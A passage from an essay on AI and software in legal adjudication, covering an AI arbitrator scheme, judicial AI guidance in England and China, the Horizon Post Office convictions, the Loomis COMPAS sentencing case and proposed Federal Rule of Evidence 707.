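Neither figure shows whether the awards are right. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Aceris Law, so it may reproduce any mistakes that arbitrators commonly made in them. The association could test its safeguard by giving some files to a second arbitrator who does not see the draft, then comparing the outcomes. It should also publish how often arbitrators change the draft's winner or the amount awarded.

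The scheme is easier to defend than an arbitrator's undisclosed use of AI because the parties know about the AI and consent to its use. Their consent counts for less if a large builder puts the AI arbitrator into a standard contract that a small subcontractor cannot negotiate. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors. The AI arbitrator's draft is a separate document, so the association can at least compare it with what the human arbitrator signed.

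### Guidance for judges in England and China

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges in England and Wales, their clerks and other support staff. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, it suggests that AI may help to summarise long texts and do administrative work, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges who follow the guidance would not use AI as the association does, because its AI arbitrator does the analysis as well as the summary.

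The senior judge responsible for AI, Lord Justice Birss, emphasised judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, says that AI will support judicial decisions but not replace them, and promises strict safeguards and robust testing. This stricter limit makes sense because parties in an English court, unlike parties to the AI arbitration, do not choose their judge's tools.

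China also keeps judges responsible but encourages them to use AI far more widely. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinions of December 2022, AI may not replace a judge however advanced it becomes, its results are only for reference, and users may stop using it at any time. In the same opinions, the court promotes software that finds similar cases, helps prepare legal documents and warns when a judgment departs from those in comparable cases. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a system that supports judges in most stages of a case, including drafting.

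A software warning that a judgment is unusual could expose a careless or corrupt decision. It could also discourage a judge from departing from earlier cases when the facts justify it, particularly if the judge's superiors see the warning too. The judge would be formally free to disagree with the software and fully responsible for the result, but might have good career reasons to follow it.

### The Horizon convictions

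Courts also use evidence from computers. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, treated shortfalls in Horizon's figures as missing money. Faults in the software, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, caused many of the shortfalls.

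A rule of evidence made these faults harder to expose. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. Parliament repealed that requirement on the recommendation of the Law Commission, its adviser on law reform. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Defendants needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could provide it. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, tried and failed to obtain more of Horizon's data before her trial in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

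In 2019 the High Court found that the Post Office's Horizon accounting system contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 subpostmasters' convictions in 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

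The Post Office's Horizon system was conventional software that engineers could have read line by line, but that did not help people who had no access to it or to its fault reports. The presumption that a computer was working properly makes even less sense for AI, because an agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong may be working as its developer expects. A court needs to know how often such a system errs and whether it erred in the case at hand. The party that relies on a disputed record should have to disclose the version of the system that produced it, its known faults and any relevant test results. Courts could keep a lighter rule for routine records that nobody has a reason to question.

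### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing even though neither they nor the defendant could inspect how it was calculated. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report from the risk-assessment software COMPAS that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The company that sold COMPAS treated the software's weighting of each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy, and that it described groups of offenders instead of him.

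The court upheld Loomis's six-year prison sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports containing a score to include warnings for judges about the secret method, the reliance on group data and studies suggesting that such scores might be unfair to minorities.

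Letting defendants correct the inputs protects them from errors such as a wrong date of birth, but not from a tool that gives a factor the wrong weight. The written warnings resemble the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias and probably help about as little. A judge who has seen "high risk" cannot easily tell whether the other reasons would have led to the same sentence without that label. Requiring the seller to disclose its method, at least to an expert for the defence, would have been a better condition.

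### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party might avoid that test by presenting an AI system's output through a witness who only ran the system. The other side cannot cross-examine the software, and the witness may know nothing about how it works. A proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the standards of Rule 702 to output presented this way.

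Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Civil liberties lawyers replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

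The committee declined to advance the rule on 7 May 2026 and revised it instead, as its chair explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Under the new draft, a party would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough.

Under the accompanying note, a court should usually exclude evidence from a system if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. An expert can overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and showing that it has a low error rate, for instance through validation studies. The court should also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators had access to the system. Those last conditions would have helped the Horizon defendants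 more than an explanation from the Post Office's own expert.

Rule 707 is not in force. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a session with technical experts for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the courts' AI rules project.

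Even if the rule takes effect, it will leave large gaps. The first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which many commenters considered too broad. The revision covers only AI that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it probably would not cover an ordinary accounting program like Horizon. The rule also would not cover a score like the one in *Loomis*, because the federal rules of evidence do not bind state courts and mostly do not apply at sentencing.
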